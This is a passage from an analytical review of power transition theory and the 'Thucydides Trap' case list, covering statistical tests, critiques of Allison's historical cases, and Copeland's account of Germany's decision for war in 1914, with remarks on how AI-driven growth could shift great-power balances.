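The results, which they reprinted in 1992, give the share of pairs that went to war.

| Distribution of power within the pair | All great powers | Three or four strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 17 of 75 (23%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Equal, without overtaking | 4 of 18 (22%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| Overtaking | 12 of 26 (46%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |

Pairs of states in which one overtook the other fought about twice as often as other pairs, and about three times as often among the strongest states. Organski and Kugler had found this relationship only among contenders, but here it holds for all great powers. The rate of war after an overtaking is close to the 50% found in the original test.

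In other respects the result is less favourable to the theory. Overtaking is no longer a necessary condition for war, since 21 of the 33 pairs that fought had not gone through one. Equal pairs without an overtaking fought no more often than unequal ones, which suggests that parity alone does not make war more likely. This did not change when Houweling and Siccama tightened the threshold for equality to 10%, and one of ten equal pairs fought.

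The observations in the larger sample are still not independent. The 11 warring pairs among the strongest states come from five conflicts: the Crimean War, the Franco-Prussian War, the two world wars and the Korean War. The world wars account for six of the 11 pairs.

One of the coding rules is also questionable. Houweling and Siccama counted an overtaking whenever a state joined the great powers with a higher score than an existing member. China joined in 1950, the year it began fighting American and British troops in Korea, so the researchers list China, Britain and the United States among the states that had both a transition and a war between 1946 and 1965. But they counted this transition because they had begun to include China, not because China had just grown past another power. The rule could therefore produce an overtaking without the gradual catching-up that the theory describes.

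Houweling and Siccama also examined states one at a time. In 14 of the 20 cases in which a leading state went through a transition, it fought a war with another leading power. In the eight cases without a transition, only two states did, Britain in the Crimean War and the United States in the Second World War, and both fought an opponent that had gone through one. Houweling and Siccama considered transitions a very powerful explanation of which states take part in wars. They explained the six peaceful transition cases individually. Two states belonged to the Holy Alliance, the conservative league that followed the Napoleonic Wars. Russia had just finished one war and faced unrest at home. The other three were the United States, the Soviet Union and China between 1966 and 1975, which all had nuclear weapons to deter each other.

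Each explanation is plausible, but a theory becomes hard to refute if its supporters can explain away every exception afterwards. The nuclear cases matter most today, but three states in a single decade are too few to settle whether nuclear weapons deter war. Still, these are the only listed cases in which every state in transition had strong reason to fear nuclear retaliation.

Whether a war between two states becomes a world war may depend on something other than their relative power. Houweling and Siccama suggest that wars spread when power is widely dispersed, because no state is strong enough to contain them. Britain's share of capability was lower in 1914 and 1939 than at any earlier time since 1816. During a crisis in 1875, Britain and Russia warned Germany against moving further against France, but in July 1914 Britain waited. Kim and Morrow reach a similar conclusion by arguing that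 no government starts a war it expects to be long and bloody, so power transitions can cause only the small wars that sometimes grow into large ones. A test that counts only major wars, as the theory's original test did, therefore combines the risk that a war starts with the risk that other states join it.

### Great powers before industrialisation

Kim extended the theory to the period before industrialisation, which Organski had excluded, by adding allies' support to each great power's own strength. He had already included alliances in his 1989 and 1991 tests of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. In a 1992 article he applied the method to 1648 to 1815, using an index of power built from army size, population and naval strength.

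He found that war was most likely when the challenger and its supporters approached the strength of the dominant state and its supporters. In his data, the weaker side's strength ranges from about 15% of the stronger side's to full equality. Moving from the bottom of this range to the top raises the estimated probability of war from 62% to 96%. The calculation sets every other influence to zero, so neither figure is a realistic forecast. The result is better summarized as a roughly 14-fold increase in the odds of war.

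Much of that increase occurs before parity. Kim's formula gives 92% when the weaker side is at 80% of the stronger, and reaching equality adds less than four percentage points. Because the formula assumes a smooth rise, it could not show a sudden change at 80% if there were one.

Kim counted a state as a great power only if it held at least a tenth of the world's ocean-going naval capability, partly because he lacked naval data for the others. This rule excludes states below the threshold regardless of their army strength or population, including Austria and Prussia, two of the main belligerents in the Seven Years' War, as well as Sweden and the Ottoman Empire.

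If the result is right, parity can be dangerous even without industrial growth. A state can approach or leave parity by gaining or losing allies, perhaps within months. A sudden AI-driven gain in one state's output would also give other states reasons to change sides, and a test that ignored alliances would miss this effect.

### Measuring dissatisfaction

A test of parity alone omits dissatisfaction, the theory's other condition for war. Researchers have tried several ways to measure dissatisfaction without asking leaders directly.

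Kim used alliance patterns to measure satisfaction. The method calculates how similar two states' commitments to every other state are. A challenger counts as dissatisfied if its pattern differs from the dominant state's. For the period after 1816, researchers can distinguish defence pacts, neutrality agreements and looser understandings, but for earlier centuries Kim could record only whether an alliance existed. He also treated states with similar patterns as allies even if they had signed no treaty. Alliance patterns therefore enter both his measure of satisfaction and his measure of power, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two.

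Lemke and Werner's 1996 article used military build-ups as evidence of states' attitudes to the status quo. According to Fogg's *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (2009), rapid arming by the weaker state is taken to show that it wants to change the status quo, and rapid arming by the stronger state that it wants to defend it. An advantage of this measure is that outsiders can observe a build-up before any war, but a contented state that fears an attack will also arm. Arming also raises a state's CINC score, so an apparent shift in power may partly reflect the dissatisfaction that is supposed to make the shift dangerous.

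In a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Fogg relied instead on the judgement of researchers who had coded states as revisionist or not for a database of military disputes. He used their coding to check whether the revisionist state started the fighting when two states of similar power could easily reach each other. It did so in 49% of cases under his broader definition of a power transition and 53% under the narrower one. Both figures are close to chance, although the theory predicts that the challenger will be the aggressor. The evidence for this result is weak because the coders had classed neither side as revisionist in a number of these conflicts.

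None of these measures shows how a government regards its place in the order. Houweling and Siccama knew of no study of what states said about their position during a transition. They also doubted that stated aims would help much, because people often discover what they are fighting for only after a war has begun.

### Pairs of all sizes

There have been too few great powers for a large sample. Douglas Lemke addressed this by dividing the world into regional hierarchies, each with its own leading state and local order. He estimated how far a country could project force, given the distances involved and how many miles an army could cover in a day on the local terrain. He placed states that could reach one another in the same hierarchy. DiCicco and Levy regard this as progress for the theory because it allows new predictions about states that Organski left out.

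The boundaries can still mislead. Lemke put China and India into separate hierarchies because of the Himalayas, yet they fought a war there in 1962. Fogg therefore replaced the boundaries with a continuous score that combines the larger state's power with the distance between the two states. He measured power with CINC and included nearly every pair of states from 1821 to 2001, for a total of about 572,000 pair-years (one pair of states in one year).

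Conflict began in 0.11% of all pair-years. Fogg then isolated pairs that were both highly relevant to each other and close to parity. Among pairs in the top 10% on both measures, conflict began in 3.2% of pair-years. Among those in the top 5% on both, it began in 4.4%, about 40 times the average.

Most of that fortyfold difference probably arises because large states and close neighbours fight more often than distant small ones, whatever the balance of power between them. When Fogg ranked pairs by relevance alone, the top 1% had a conflict rate of about 5%. After he controlled for relevance, parity was still associated with more conflict, but the effect was much smaller.

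His definition of war is also very broad, covering any use of force by one state against another, even without a battle. His list of power transition wars therefore includes Britain and Germany in 1899, the United States and the Soviet Union in 1958, and Nicaragua and Chile in 1976. These incidents are weak evidence about the risk of a great-power war, unless small clashes and large wars have the same causes.

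The choice of power measure seems less of a problem for the theory. Indra de Soysa, John Oneal and Yong-Hee Park tested it in 1997 with both GDP and CINC, and Fogg cites their work as evidence that the theory holds with either.

Gibler (2017) poses a more serious challenge in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, arguing that parity and conflict have a common origin. States tend to enter the international system in regional clusters, as when an empire breaks up. Neighbours that become independent together develop under similar conditions and have similar capabilities. They may also have unsettled borders and other reasons to quarrel. Their relative power then changes little, so the data show neighbours at parity having repeated disputes, even if parity does not cause them.

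Gibler tested this on disputes from 1816 to 2001. When he controlled for the conditions under which states had entered the system, the relationship between parity and the outbreak of military disputes disappeared, whichever of several indicators of those conditions he used. He also found no relationship between parity and war in the same period, and he credits a colleague with pointing out that most wars are between unequal states or coalitions.

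This is strong evidence against a general rule that equal states fight more, but weaker evidence against Organski's claim about leading powers. Gibler's explanation depends on relative power staying much the same for long periods, while Organski's theory is about the uncommon cases in which it changes. In a sample of mostly small states with stable relative power, a few overtakings among the leading powers could have a large effect that doesn't show up in the average. Houweling and Siccama's results fit both views, since static equality made no difference in their data but overtaking did.

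### Expected shifts

If the bargaining models are right, tests that use observed power have another weakness. A declining state that foresees a shift may attack early enough to prevent it, so the shift never appears in the data and the case looks like a war without a transition.

In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Bell and Johnson built a statistical model to predict states' future power and used its predictions in place of leaders' expectations. When one state's predicted chance of winning a future war against another increased, the other state became more likely to start a war against it. Fearon's commitment problem would produce this pattern.

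The result supports the preventive motive more directly than any count of overtakings, because it concerns who attacks whom as well as whether war occurs. It does not require parity, since a state could attack a much weaker rival whose prospects had improved, or a stronger one that was about to become too strong to challenge.

The method uses a model trained on past changes in power, which will make reasonable predictions as long as the future resembles the past. But leaders who expected an AI breakthrough would expect a break from past trends. They might disagree with one another far more than the leaders in the historical sample did, and a statistical forecast of a rival's power would be a poor substitute for what they believed that power would be.

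### Fast and slow transitions

A faster shift in power strengthens the declining state's motive to fight, but in Kim and Morrow's model it can also make the rising state more willing to wait. Over the range of values they considered typical, the rising state is more willing to fight if it tolerates risk, dislikes the status quo and expects war to do it little harm, and less willing if its power is growing faster.

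According to Fogg, Alsharabati concluded in 1997 that slow transitions are more dangerous, because the two states remain near parity for longer and a crisis has more time to turn into war. Fogg notes that there was little research on the subject.

Fogg expected the opposite. He measured how much the difference in power between two states had changed over the previous five years and compared each pair with itself at other times, controlling for alliances, type of government, diplomatic ties and other factors. Faster changes were associated with more conflict. The annual probability of conflict rose by about six percentage points from the slowest change in his data to the fastest.

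The fastest changes in that range are extremely rare, so an increase of one standard deviation is a more useful comparison. By his figures, this adds about 0.2 percentage points to the annual risk. That is small in absolute terms, but the average annual risk is only 0.11%, so taken at face value, the increase would roughly triple the risk for an average pair.

There are several reasons not to take it at face value as evidence about growth:

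- Fogg measured change in shares of world capability. A modest change between two giants therefore counts as faster than a dramatic one between two small states. When he divided the change by the pair's average power, which is closer to a growth gap, he found no clear relationship with conflict. That version kept the sign of the change, however, so any dangers from converging and diverging power could have cancelled out.
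- The main measure ignores direction. Conflict was more common both when the two states were rapidly converging and when they were rapidly moving apart. An AI boom that widened the dominant state's lead would count as a fast shift just as much as one that helped the challenger to catch up.
- Governments that expect a war often arm for it. This raises their CINC scores and makes the power shift look faster, although the approaching war caused the shift. Fogg acknowledges the problem. Growth that begins in the civilian economy would not have the same connection with war.

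His result and Alsharabati's can also both be true, because he estimated the risk in each year and her argument concerns the transition as a whole. Suppose the parity window lasts 14 years, as it would with a growth gap of about three percentage points, and war has a 3% chance of breaking out each year. The chance of war at some point in the transition is then about 35%. With a ten-point gap, the window would last about four years, and the annual risk would have to be about 10% to give the same total. A fast transition could therefore be three times as dangerous in any given year and still be slightly safer overall.

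A sudden change in the direction of a state's relative power may matter more than how fast that power is changing. Charles Doran proposed that the dangerous moments are "critical points", where a state's share of power peaks, bottoms out or begins to rise or fall at a different rate. Leaders then discover that their state will not have the future they had planned for. In the results that Houweling and Siccama report for the strongest states, war occurred in 11 of 20 cases with a critical point and in none of the 16 without one, a sharper division than they found for overtakings. But turning points are much easier to identify afterwards, and the cases come from the same few wars. If Doran is right, the risk from AI could begin when AI visibly changed the growth trend, even if the two states were still far from parity.

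The evidence suggests that rapid change may raise the risk of war in a given year, but it does not establish that fast transitions have been more warlike than slow ones. A fast transition is also shorter, so its total risk could be lower. There have been too few great-power overtakings to separate the two effects.

An AI growth gap could also lie well outside the range these tests cover. In the decades before 1914, Germany's economy grew only about one percentage point a year faster than Britain's. China's grew roughly six or seven points faster than America's for much of the three decades after 1980, but the samples described here end by 2001, before China came close to American output. A gap of ten points or more between two great powers, lasting through the whole parity window, would have no precedent in the data. Houweling and Siccama had capability figures only for every fifth year,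 so a transition that fast could begin and end between two of their observations.

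## The Thucydides Trap case list and its critics

Few people outside political science have read the statistical tests. Most people who have heard that rising powers tend to end up at war know the idea from a list of 16 historical rivalries, 12 of which ended in war. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, led the project that produced the list and named the pattern the "Thucydides Trap".

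### The phrase and the project

Thucydides, an Athenian general, wrote a history of the war between Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BC. Allison took the name from a sentence usually translated as saying that the rise of Athens, and the fear this caused in Sparta, made war inevitable. China Heritage's *Watching China Watching* traces the idea to Allison's August 2012 article in the *Financial Times*. Allison published his count of historical cases in *The Thucydides Trap*, an article in *The Atlantic* in September 2015, and expanded it into a book, *Destined for War*, in 2017.

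In Allison's account, a rising power grows more confident and demands more say, while the ruling power grows fearful and more determined to defend its position. A crisis that the two would normally contain, like the assassination of an archduke in 1914, can then set off a chain of reactions that ends in a war neither wanted. Allison wrote in 2015 that, judging by the historical record, war between the United States and China in the coming decades was more likely than not, though not inevitable.

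Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center set out to find every case since 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a major ruling power. According to the center's *Resources and Methodology*, they started with broad histories by writers such as Paul Kennedy and A. J. P. Taylor and noted the rivalries that fit this description. They then compared these with leading accounts of each case, using *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle disagreements and avoiding interpretations of their own.

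In the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, a ruling power can lead a region, such as continental Europe, or a single domain, such as the sea. A rising power is a rival whose economic or military strength is growing fast enough to threaten that lead. The *Case File* sets no numerical threshold for either, on the grounds that scholars have no agreed measure of national power. It defines war as a conflict that kills at least 1,000 people a year. The table lists its cases.

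| Period | Ruling power | Rising power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 15th century | Portugal | Spain | No war |
| Early 16th century | France | Habsburgs | Habsburg–Valois Wars |
| 16th–17th centuries | Habsburgs | Ottoman Empire | Ottoman–Habsburg wars |
| Early 17th century | Habsburgs | Sweden | Thirty Years' War |
| Mid-to-late 17th century | Dutch Republic | England | Anglo-Dutch Wars |
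| Late 17th to mid-18th centuries | France | Britain | Four wars, ending with the Seven Years' War |
| Late 18th and early 19th centuries | Britain | France | French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars |
| Mid-19th century | France and Britain | Russia | Crimean War |
| Mid-19th century | France | Germany | Franco-Prussian War |
| Late 19th and early 20th centuries | China and Russia | Japan | Sino-Japanese and Russo-Japanese Wars |
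| Early 20th century | Britain | United States | No war |
| Early 20th century | Britain, supported by France and Russia | Germany | First World War |
| Mid-20th century | Soviet Union, France and Britain | Germany | Second World War |
| Mid-20th century | United States | Japan | Second World War |
| 1940s–1980s | United States | Soviet Union | No war |
| 1990s onwards | Britain and France | Germany | No war |

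### What 12 out of 16 can show

Twelve out of 16 is 75%, but 16 cases are too few for a precise estimate. Even if the cases were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 93%.

The cases are not independent. Britain or England is in eight of the 16 rivalries, and Germany is in four. The Second World War accounts for two of the 12 wars. The Habsburgs' wars with France and with the Ottomans overlapped, and the French king sought an Ottoman alliance against the Habsburgs. Counting the Second World War once leaves 11 wars in 15 cases, or 73%, which is close to the original 75% but rests on one fewer case.

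A more basic problem is that the list has no comparison group. It contains only shifts in power, so it cannot show whether great powers whose relative strength stayed the same fought any less. Houweling and Siccama included pairs without an overtaking and found that overtaking was associated with more war. The list's 75% war rate may mostly reflect how often European great powers used to fight.

The cases also differ greatly in length. The Ottoman-Habsburg wars began in 1526 and ended in 1699. If two states have a 1% chance of going to war in any year, they have an 82% chance of at least one war over those 173 years, but only an 18% chance over 20 years. A count that gives a 173-year rivalry the same weight as a 20-year one cannot be turned into a forecast for the next few decades.

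Steve Chan makes selection bias one of his main objections in *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations*. A war gives historians a reason to write about the rivalry that preceded it, but when one state passes another peacefully, they may never describe the change as a threat to anyone's position. Suppose half of all such rivalries end in war, and general histories identify 90% of those but only 30% of the peaceful ones. A list drawn from those histories would show war in 75% of its cases.

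The Belfer Center replies that the usual concerns about selection bias do not apply because it sought "the entire universe of cases" rather than a sample. That would be a good answer if the list were complete, but the researchers compiled it from the same general histories and have been inviting readers to propose more cases. The list also departs slightly from its stated period, since Spain and Portugal settled their dispute in 1494, six years before the period begins.

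The researchers also report that only six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 in a standard dataset meet their criteria. The six include both world wars, so their importance is far out of proportion to their number, but most wars in that period were unrelated to one major power displacing another.

### What Thucydides wrote

Some critics object to the name. The historian Arthur Waldron argues in a scathing review that the classicists Donald Kagan and Ernst Badian proved long ago that no such trap exists in the Greek text. The Foreign Policy Research Institute republished the review as *There is no Thucydides Trap* (2017).

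Neville Morley, a classicist who reviewed the book for Jackson's *Book Review Roundtable*, is more measured. He accepts that Thucydides offers something like Allison's model, and he does not think Kagan's disagreement proves that there is no trap. But he argues that the word usually translated as "inevitable" is closer to "compelled" or "forced", and that the narrative leaves plenty of room for individual decisions and chance. In the same roundtable, Rosemary Foot of Oxford lists other causes in Thucydides, including pressure from allies and the Athenian leader Pericles's refusal to give way over the city of Megara. She adds that Thucydides offers no direct evidence that fear of Athens motivated the Spartans.

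Morley points out that it suits Allison better if Thucydides thought the war was avoidable, because Allison wants readers to believe that leaders have a choice. The dispute has little bearing on the list, since the other 16 rivalries could still show the pattern if Thucydides was wrong about Sparta, and Sparta would add only one more case if he was right.

### Who was ruling, and why they fought

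Foot also repeats an objection from an earlier book by Chan, that the United States had the world's largest economy by the 1870s, so Britain was no longer the leading economy when Germany overtook it. The Belfer Center's account of the British–American rivalry also puts the American economy ahead of Britain's in the early 1870s, yet the list classes Britain as the ruling power in 1914. Defining ruling power by domain offers a defence, because Britain still had the strongest navy and Germany was building a fleet to challenge it.

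This defence allows so many regions and domains that a researcher can describe almost any two quarrelling great powers as a ruling and a rising power. The Habsburgs appear as a rising power against France from 1519 and as a ruling power against the Ottomans from 1526. Both descriptions are reasonable, but a researcher who already knows that a war broke out can always find one that fits the pattern.

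In several cases the rising power was far from displacing its rival. The Belfer Center itself writes that the Crimean War exposed the weakness behind Russia's rise. Japan's output in 1941 was roughly a fifth of America's. In the Russian case, Allison can reply that perceptions matter as much as facts, since many people in Britain and France did fear Russia. That reply is weaker for Japan, because few Americans in 1941 worried that Japan would replace the United States.

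The Franco-Prussian War fits much better. Prussia had a third of France's population in 1820 and almost four-fifths by 1870, after annexing its neighbours. In the 1860s its iron and steel production rose from half of France's to more than France's. France then declared war while it believed it could still win. Even here, fear did not cause the war alone, because Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian leader, wanted a war to unite the German states and deliberately provoked one.

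In other cases, the war came before the shift in power or had begun for other reasons. According to the Belfer Center, the French economy remained backward after the revolution of 1789. France declared war on Austria in April 1792 and introduced universal conscription the following year, so the war itself produced much of the military strength that alarmed Britain. Sweden joined the Thirty Years' War in 1630, 12 years after it began.

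The First World War is the hardest case to classify. Many scholars think that Germany's fear of Russia mattered more than its rivalry with Britain. The Belfer Center's account includes the evidence for this view. Germans expected the Russian army to outnumber theirs by three to one by 1917, and French-financed railways were cutting Russia's mobilisation time to two weeks, though the German war plan assumed six. The account treats the rivalry between Germany and Russia as a second Thucydides Trap alongside the British one. If Russia was the rising power that mattered, the case still counts as a war, so the total stays at 12. But Germany would then be the state that feared decline, which supports a rival argument that slowing powers are the dangerous ones.

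### Missing rivalries

Foot mainly objects that Allison left out relevant cases. Japan became the world's second-largest economy and looked to many Americans like a serious challenger from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. In 1990, some 68% of Americans thought Japan's economic threat was greater than the Soviet military threat. Foot also points to the Soviet Union, a dissatisfied power that China, Germany and Japan all overtook late in the twentieth century. None of these four rivalries led to war when one power overtook the other or seemed about to. Adding them would make the count 12 wars in 20 cases, or 60%.

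The list includes Germany's rise against Britain and France after 1990, although the three were allies and war between them was hardly conceivable. It is therefore difficult to justify leaving out Japan's rise against the United States on the grounds that Japan was an American ally and never really threatened to take over.

David Kang and Xinru Ma, who study the international relations of East Asia, object more broadly that the evidence about power transitions comes mostly from Europe. They argue that it is a poor guide to a region where China was for centuries much stronger than its neighbours and dynasties fell more often through internal troubles than through the rise of a foreign rival. The Belfer Center acknowledges that most of its cases are European. In 11 of the 16, every party is a European state, and the only East Asian ruling power on the list is China, which faced Japan in 1894.

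A less European list would not necessarily show a lower rate of war. Japan invaded Korea in 1592 as a step toward conquering China, and the Manchus fought the Ming dynasty for decades before replacing it in the seventeenth century. Including both cases would raise Allison's rate to 14 of 18, or 78%. The long periods of calm under Chinese preponderance are roughly what Organski would have expected, since no state was close to displacing China, so they are not counterexamples. Kang and Ma's objection is therefore a reason to distrust the 75% figure, but it does not show whether the figure is too high or too low.

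### The New York University replication

Graduate students and faculty at New York University have repeated the Harvard project using the same variables, method and historical literature, and last updated their results in September 2025. They criticise the Belfer Center for never formally defining "rising power" and "ruling power". They also think war is the wrong outcome to study, because a relationship can deteriorate badly without it, and would prefer to measure the quality of relations between the two states.

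The replication produced 21 cases. The team then removed three that it attributed to dynastic or religious rivalry, because it considered such rivalry irrelevant to the United States and China. It applied the same rule to Harvard's list.

| List | Cases kept | Wars | Share ending in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, original | 16 | 12 | 75.0% |
| Harvard, after NYU's exclusions | 14 | 10 | 71.4% |
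| NYU, after exclusions | 18 | 12 | 66.7% |

There are too few cases to distinguish these rates. The 95% interval for the NYU figure runs from about 41% to 87%, which includes the other two. The agreement is also less reassuring because the two teams read the same books. A replication that started from East Asian or Ottoman histories would have been a stronger test.

The exclusions look somewhat arbitrary. The team removed two cases from Harvard's list, France against the Habsburgs and France against Britain, but kept Sweden against the Habsburgs, although the Swedish king raised money for that war by presenting himself as the champion of the Protestants.

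The NYU team most emphasises that neither list contains a war since the Second World War, a period of rules-based order that it calls the post-Westphalian era. It credits nuclear deterrence, trade and other new restraints, and expects any conflict between the United States and China to stay below direct war. Each list has only two cases from this era. If the old 75% risk of war still applied, two rivalries in a row would end peacefully about 6% of the time, which suggests that something has changed. But one of Harvard's two cases is Germany's rise among its allies after 1990. That leaves the Cold War, and one case is not enough to tell which of the proposed restraints kept the peace, or whether it was luck.

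### Prevention and its lessons

Allison has never claimed that the list makes war certain. According to the Belfer Center's description of his book, reproduced in Naked Capitalism's *America and China* (2017), the book aims "not to predict the future but to prevent it", and "imaginative statecraft" averted war in the four peaceful cases. Henry Kissinger, in a comment in the Belfer Center's *Press Reviews and Praise*, hoped that the United States and China would become the fifth peaceful case. Allison also grants that every case is unique, and cites the Harvard historian Ernest May's advice to write down the differences between two situations as well as the similarities.

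This answers critics who accuse him of fatalism. It also makes the exact rate less important, since even a 30% chance of war between nuclear powers would be reason enough for alarm. But someone who wants to prevent a war needs the peaceful cases even more, because they show how war was avoided. The list omits Japan's rise, and with it how the American and Japanese governments handled that rise. Foot describes how both reviewed their defence policies in 1995 and agreed on new guidelines for military cooperation in 1997.

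Some of the peaceful cases on the list owe little to imagination. Spain and Portugal had just been through costly wars, and neither king could risk excommunication by a pope who had offered to divide the new lands between them. Britain gave way to the United States partly because it had more pressing enemies closer to home. In 1904 the head of the Royal Navy thought that Britain could not escape "an overwhelming and humiliating defeat" in a war with the United States, and that preparing for one was a waste of time.

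Allison's book also suggests that cultural differences could turn the rivalry between the United States and China into war. Mira Rapp-Hooper, then at Yale, objects in Jackson's roundtable that culture plays no part in any of Allison's other case studies, so they don't support this claim.

### How the list differs from Organski's theory

Tadeusz Kugler, a power transition researcher, calls Allison's project a "rebranding of near seventy years of research" in the roundtable by DiCicco and colleagues. Allison does draw on that research, but he leaves out much of the theory. Organski required the challenger to be dissatisfied with the existing order, whereas Allison treats friction as a normal result of one state's rise and another's fear. Organski's followers measure power and look for parity, while the Belfer Center relies on historians' descriptions. Organski also focused on leadership of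 the whole international system in the industrial age, so he would have excluded the first six rivalries on the list, which largely predate 1750.

Allison and power transition theorists explain the three peaceful cases since 1750 differently. The United States overtook Britain, but power transition theorists regard it as a satisfied state. Germany after 1990 was content with the European order, which it had helped to build. The Soviet Union was dissatisfied, but by most estimates its output never came close to that of the United States, although it did catch up on indices that count steel and soldiers. If output is the right measure, power transition theory would not have predicted war in any of the three cases. Allison treats them as narrow escapes from which today's leaders can learn, whereas on Organski's account each lacked at least one of the conditions for war, and diplomatic skill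 could not reproduce that absence.

Power transition theory also makes a more modest claim than Allison does, since only half of the overtakings in its 1980 test ended in a major war. Allison's 75% comes from a weaker method and is not a finding of power transition theory.

### The phrase in politics

Pekingnology's *Xi Jinping on the Thucydides Trap* found four occasions between 2014 and 2024 when the phrase came up in reports of President Xi Jinping's public remarks or meetings. In 2014 he urged countries to work together to avoid the trap. In Seattle in September 2015 he denied that it existed, but warned that major countries could create such traps for themselves through repeated miscalculation. In October 2023 he told American senators that it was "not inevitable".

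Observers disagree about why Beijing has given Allison so much attention. According to Harvard Kennedy School, he visits China quarterly and discusses with Xi and his advisers how to escape the trap. Charlie Parton, a former British diplomat, thinks the Communist Party values Allison as an American it can quote to support its claim that the United States wants to hold China back. Pekingnology sees the contact as Beijing's effort to keep a theory it rejects from misleading Washington.

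Xi used the phrase more directly in Beijing on 14 May 2026, when he asked whether the two countries could "overcome the Thucydides Trap" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, 2026). His opening remarks did not mention American decline (transcript in Senate Democrats, *President Trump Holds a Bilat with Xi Jinping of China in Beijing*, 2026), but the analogy implies it. President Donald Trump wrote the next day that Xi had been referring to the United States under Joe Biden (Good Morning America, 2026).

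Xi raised the Thucydides Trap again at the White House on 24 September. Wang (2026), in *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*, quotes him saying it "can be overcome". Garekar (2026), in *Trump, Xi urge pursuit of common ground as they meet*, reports that Trump had reacted vehemently in private when he heard the term in May. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think-tank, told Garekar that by using the term, China accepts the theory's premise that China is a rising power and a threat to the United States.

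Chan worries that describing power transitions as dangerous could be self-fulfilling, because leaders who believe it may treat each other as enemies. Morley similarly argues that Allison's warning could lead governments to arm as easily as to negotiate.

The phrase also raises the question of which country is ahead, and the two governments may disagree. Evan Medeiros, who advised President Barack Obama on Asia, told Garekar that Beijing sees the 2025 trade war and the Busan truce as the point when it achieved equal status with the United States. If he is right, the Chinese government bases its belief in parity on a trade dispute rather than on any measure of output.

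## Historical studies of which side starts the war

The statistical tests show which kinds of states fought, but seldom which government wanted the war or why. To find out, historians and some political scientists have studied the minutes, letters and diaries of the people who decided. These records can show whether ministers worried about a rival's growth before they chose war, and whether they turned down a peace they could have had. If AI speeds up growth in one great power but not another, this evidence could also help us judge whether the government pulling ahead or the one falling behind is more likely to attack.

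### Strong states that expect to decline

Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that the state most likely to start a major war is the one with the strongest military, when its leaders expect a deep decline. Leaders who want only security, and are neither greedy nor fanatical, may still choose war because they cannot be sure what a rival will do once it is stronger. Copeland calls such a state "dominant", by which he means only that it has the strongest military. In this sense the dominant state in 1914 was Germany, which had the most powerful army, although Britain still led the international order.

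Like Levy, Copeland sees no reason for a rising state to attack when it could wait. He adds that this holds even if the state wants status more than safety, because it gains the most status from a war it wins quickly and with few losses.

In Copeland's theory, the military strength a declining state needs before it attacks depends on the number of great powers. If there are several, it needs clear military superiority, since it may have to fight a coalition. If there are only two, it can attack when they are roughly equal, and sometimes when it is the weaker. The decline must also look deep and inevitable. Copeland therefore separates military power from economic power and from potential power, meaning resources such as population and raw materials that a state could later turn into output. A state that has let its army shrink can rebuild it, but it can do little about a rival with far more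 people and land. By this reasoning, an AI lead would be most dangerous if the trailing state saw no way to copy it, and less dangerous if that state expected to adopt the technology soon.

Copeland examines the two world wars and seven earlier major wars, from the Peloponnesian War to the Napoleonic Wars. He finds that a declining great power brought on the fighting in all nine, and he sees the same pattern in the crises of the early Cold War. But he chose cases that involved a war or a serious crisis. Every leading power declines eventually, and a study of such cases cannot show how often declining powers stay at peace.

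Copeland also draws on the power transition researchers Jacek Kugler and William Domke, who estimated that Germany had almost as much usable military power as Britain, France and Russia combined in 1914, and almost twice as much as Britain and France in 1939–40. Organski's followers compare Germany with Britain, which it had overtaken, while Copeland compares it with Russia, whose growth it feared.

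### Germany in July 1914

After the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, Germany urged Austria-Hungary to take a hard line against Serbia, which Russia protected. Most historians accept that Russia's growth frightened German leaders, but they disagree about whether those leaders wanted a general war or only risked one. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Copeland and Marc Trachtenberg, a historian at the University of California, Los Angeles, argue opposite sides of this question. Copeland reduces the dispute to how German leaders ranked five outcomes, with 1 as the best.

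| Outcome | Ranking according to Copeland | Ranking that Copeland attributes to Trachtenberg |
|---|---|---|
| Continental war with Austrian support | 1 | 4 |
| War confined to the Balkans | 2 | 1 |
| Negotiated peace | 3 | 2 |
| Status quo | 4 | 3 |
| Continental war without Austrian support | 5 | 5 |

If Trachtenberg is right, a better-handled crisis could have ended peacefully. If Copeland is right, Germany would have avoided any settlement it was offered.

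Copeland starts from a change in German behaviour between the winter of 1912–13 and July 1914. That winter, Austria and Russia both mobilised on their common border, and Germany held Austria back. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg wrote to Vienna in February 1913 that forcing a solution would be a grave error when conditions might improve. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told his Austrian counterpart that a European war had to come sooner or later, but that "the aggression must come from the Slavs". Copeland attributes the restraint to Germany's unfinished military build-up. By July 1914 Germany was ready, and Russia would not complete its own programme until about 1917.

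The motive appears in the diary of Kurt Riezler, Bethmann's secretary. On 6 July 1914, Riezler recorded the chancellor's view that an attack on Serbia could lead to a world war and that "the future belongs to Russia". Two days later, Bethmann said that if Russia or France held back and war did not come, Germany would "still" have a chance of splitting its enemies' alliance. Copeland infers from the word "still" that a war confined to the Balkans was only the second choice, after a general war.

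Copeland also asks why Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, when it did not plan to fight Russia until weeks later, but held back its declaration against France, which it meant to attack first. He answers that Berlin wanted to stop Russia and Austria from reaching a settlement. That same day Moltke, alarmed that the Kaiser wanted to halt the advance in the west, complained that all they needed now was for Russia to back off as well.

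Trachtenberg replies that French and Russian leaders also thought it better to fight now than later, and that Germany was reacting to Russian military preparations. He adds that a government may refuse to compromise as a bargaining tactic, because the danger of war makes the other side give way. Copeland answers that France and Russia thought this way only because they believed Germany had made war unavoidable, and that both would have gained by waiting until 1917. He reserves the term "preventive war" for cases in which a government could have peace but chooses war because peace would leave it weaker.

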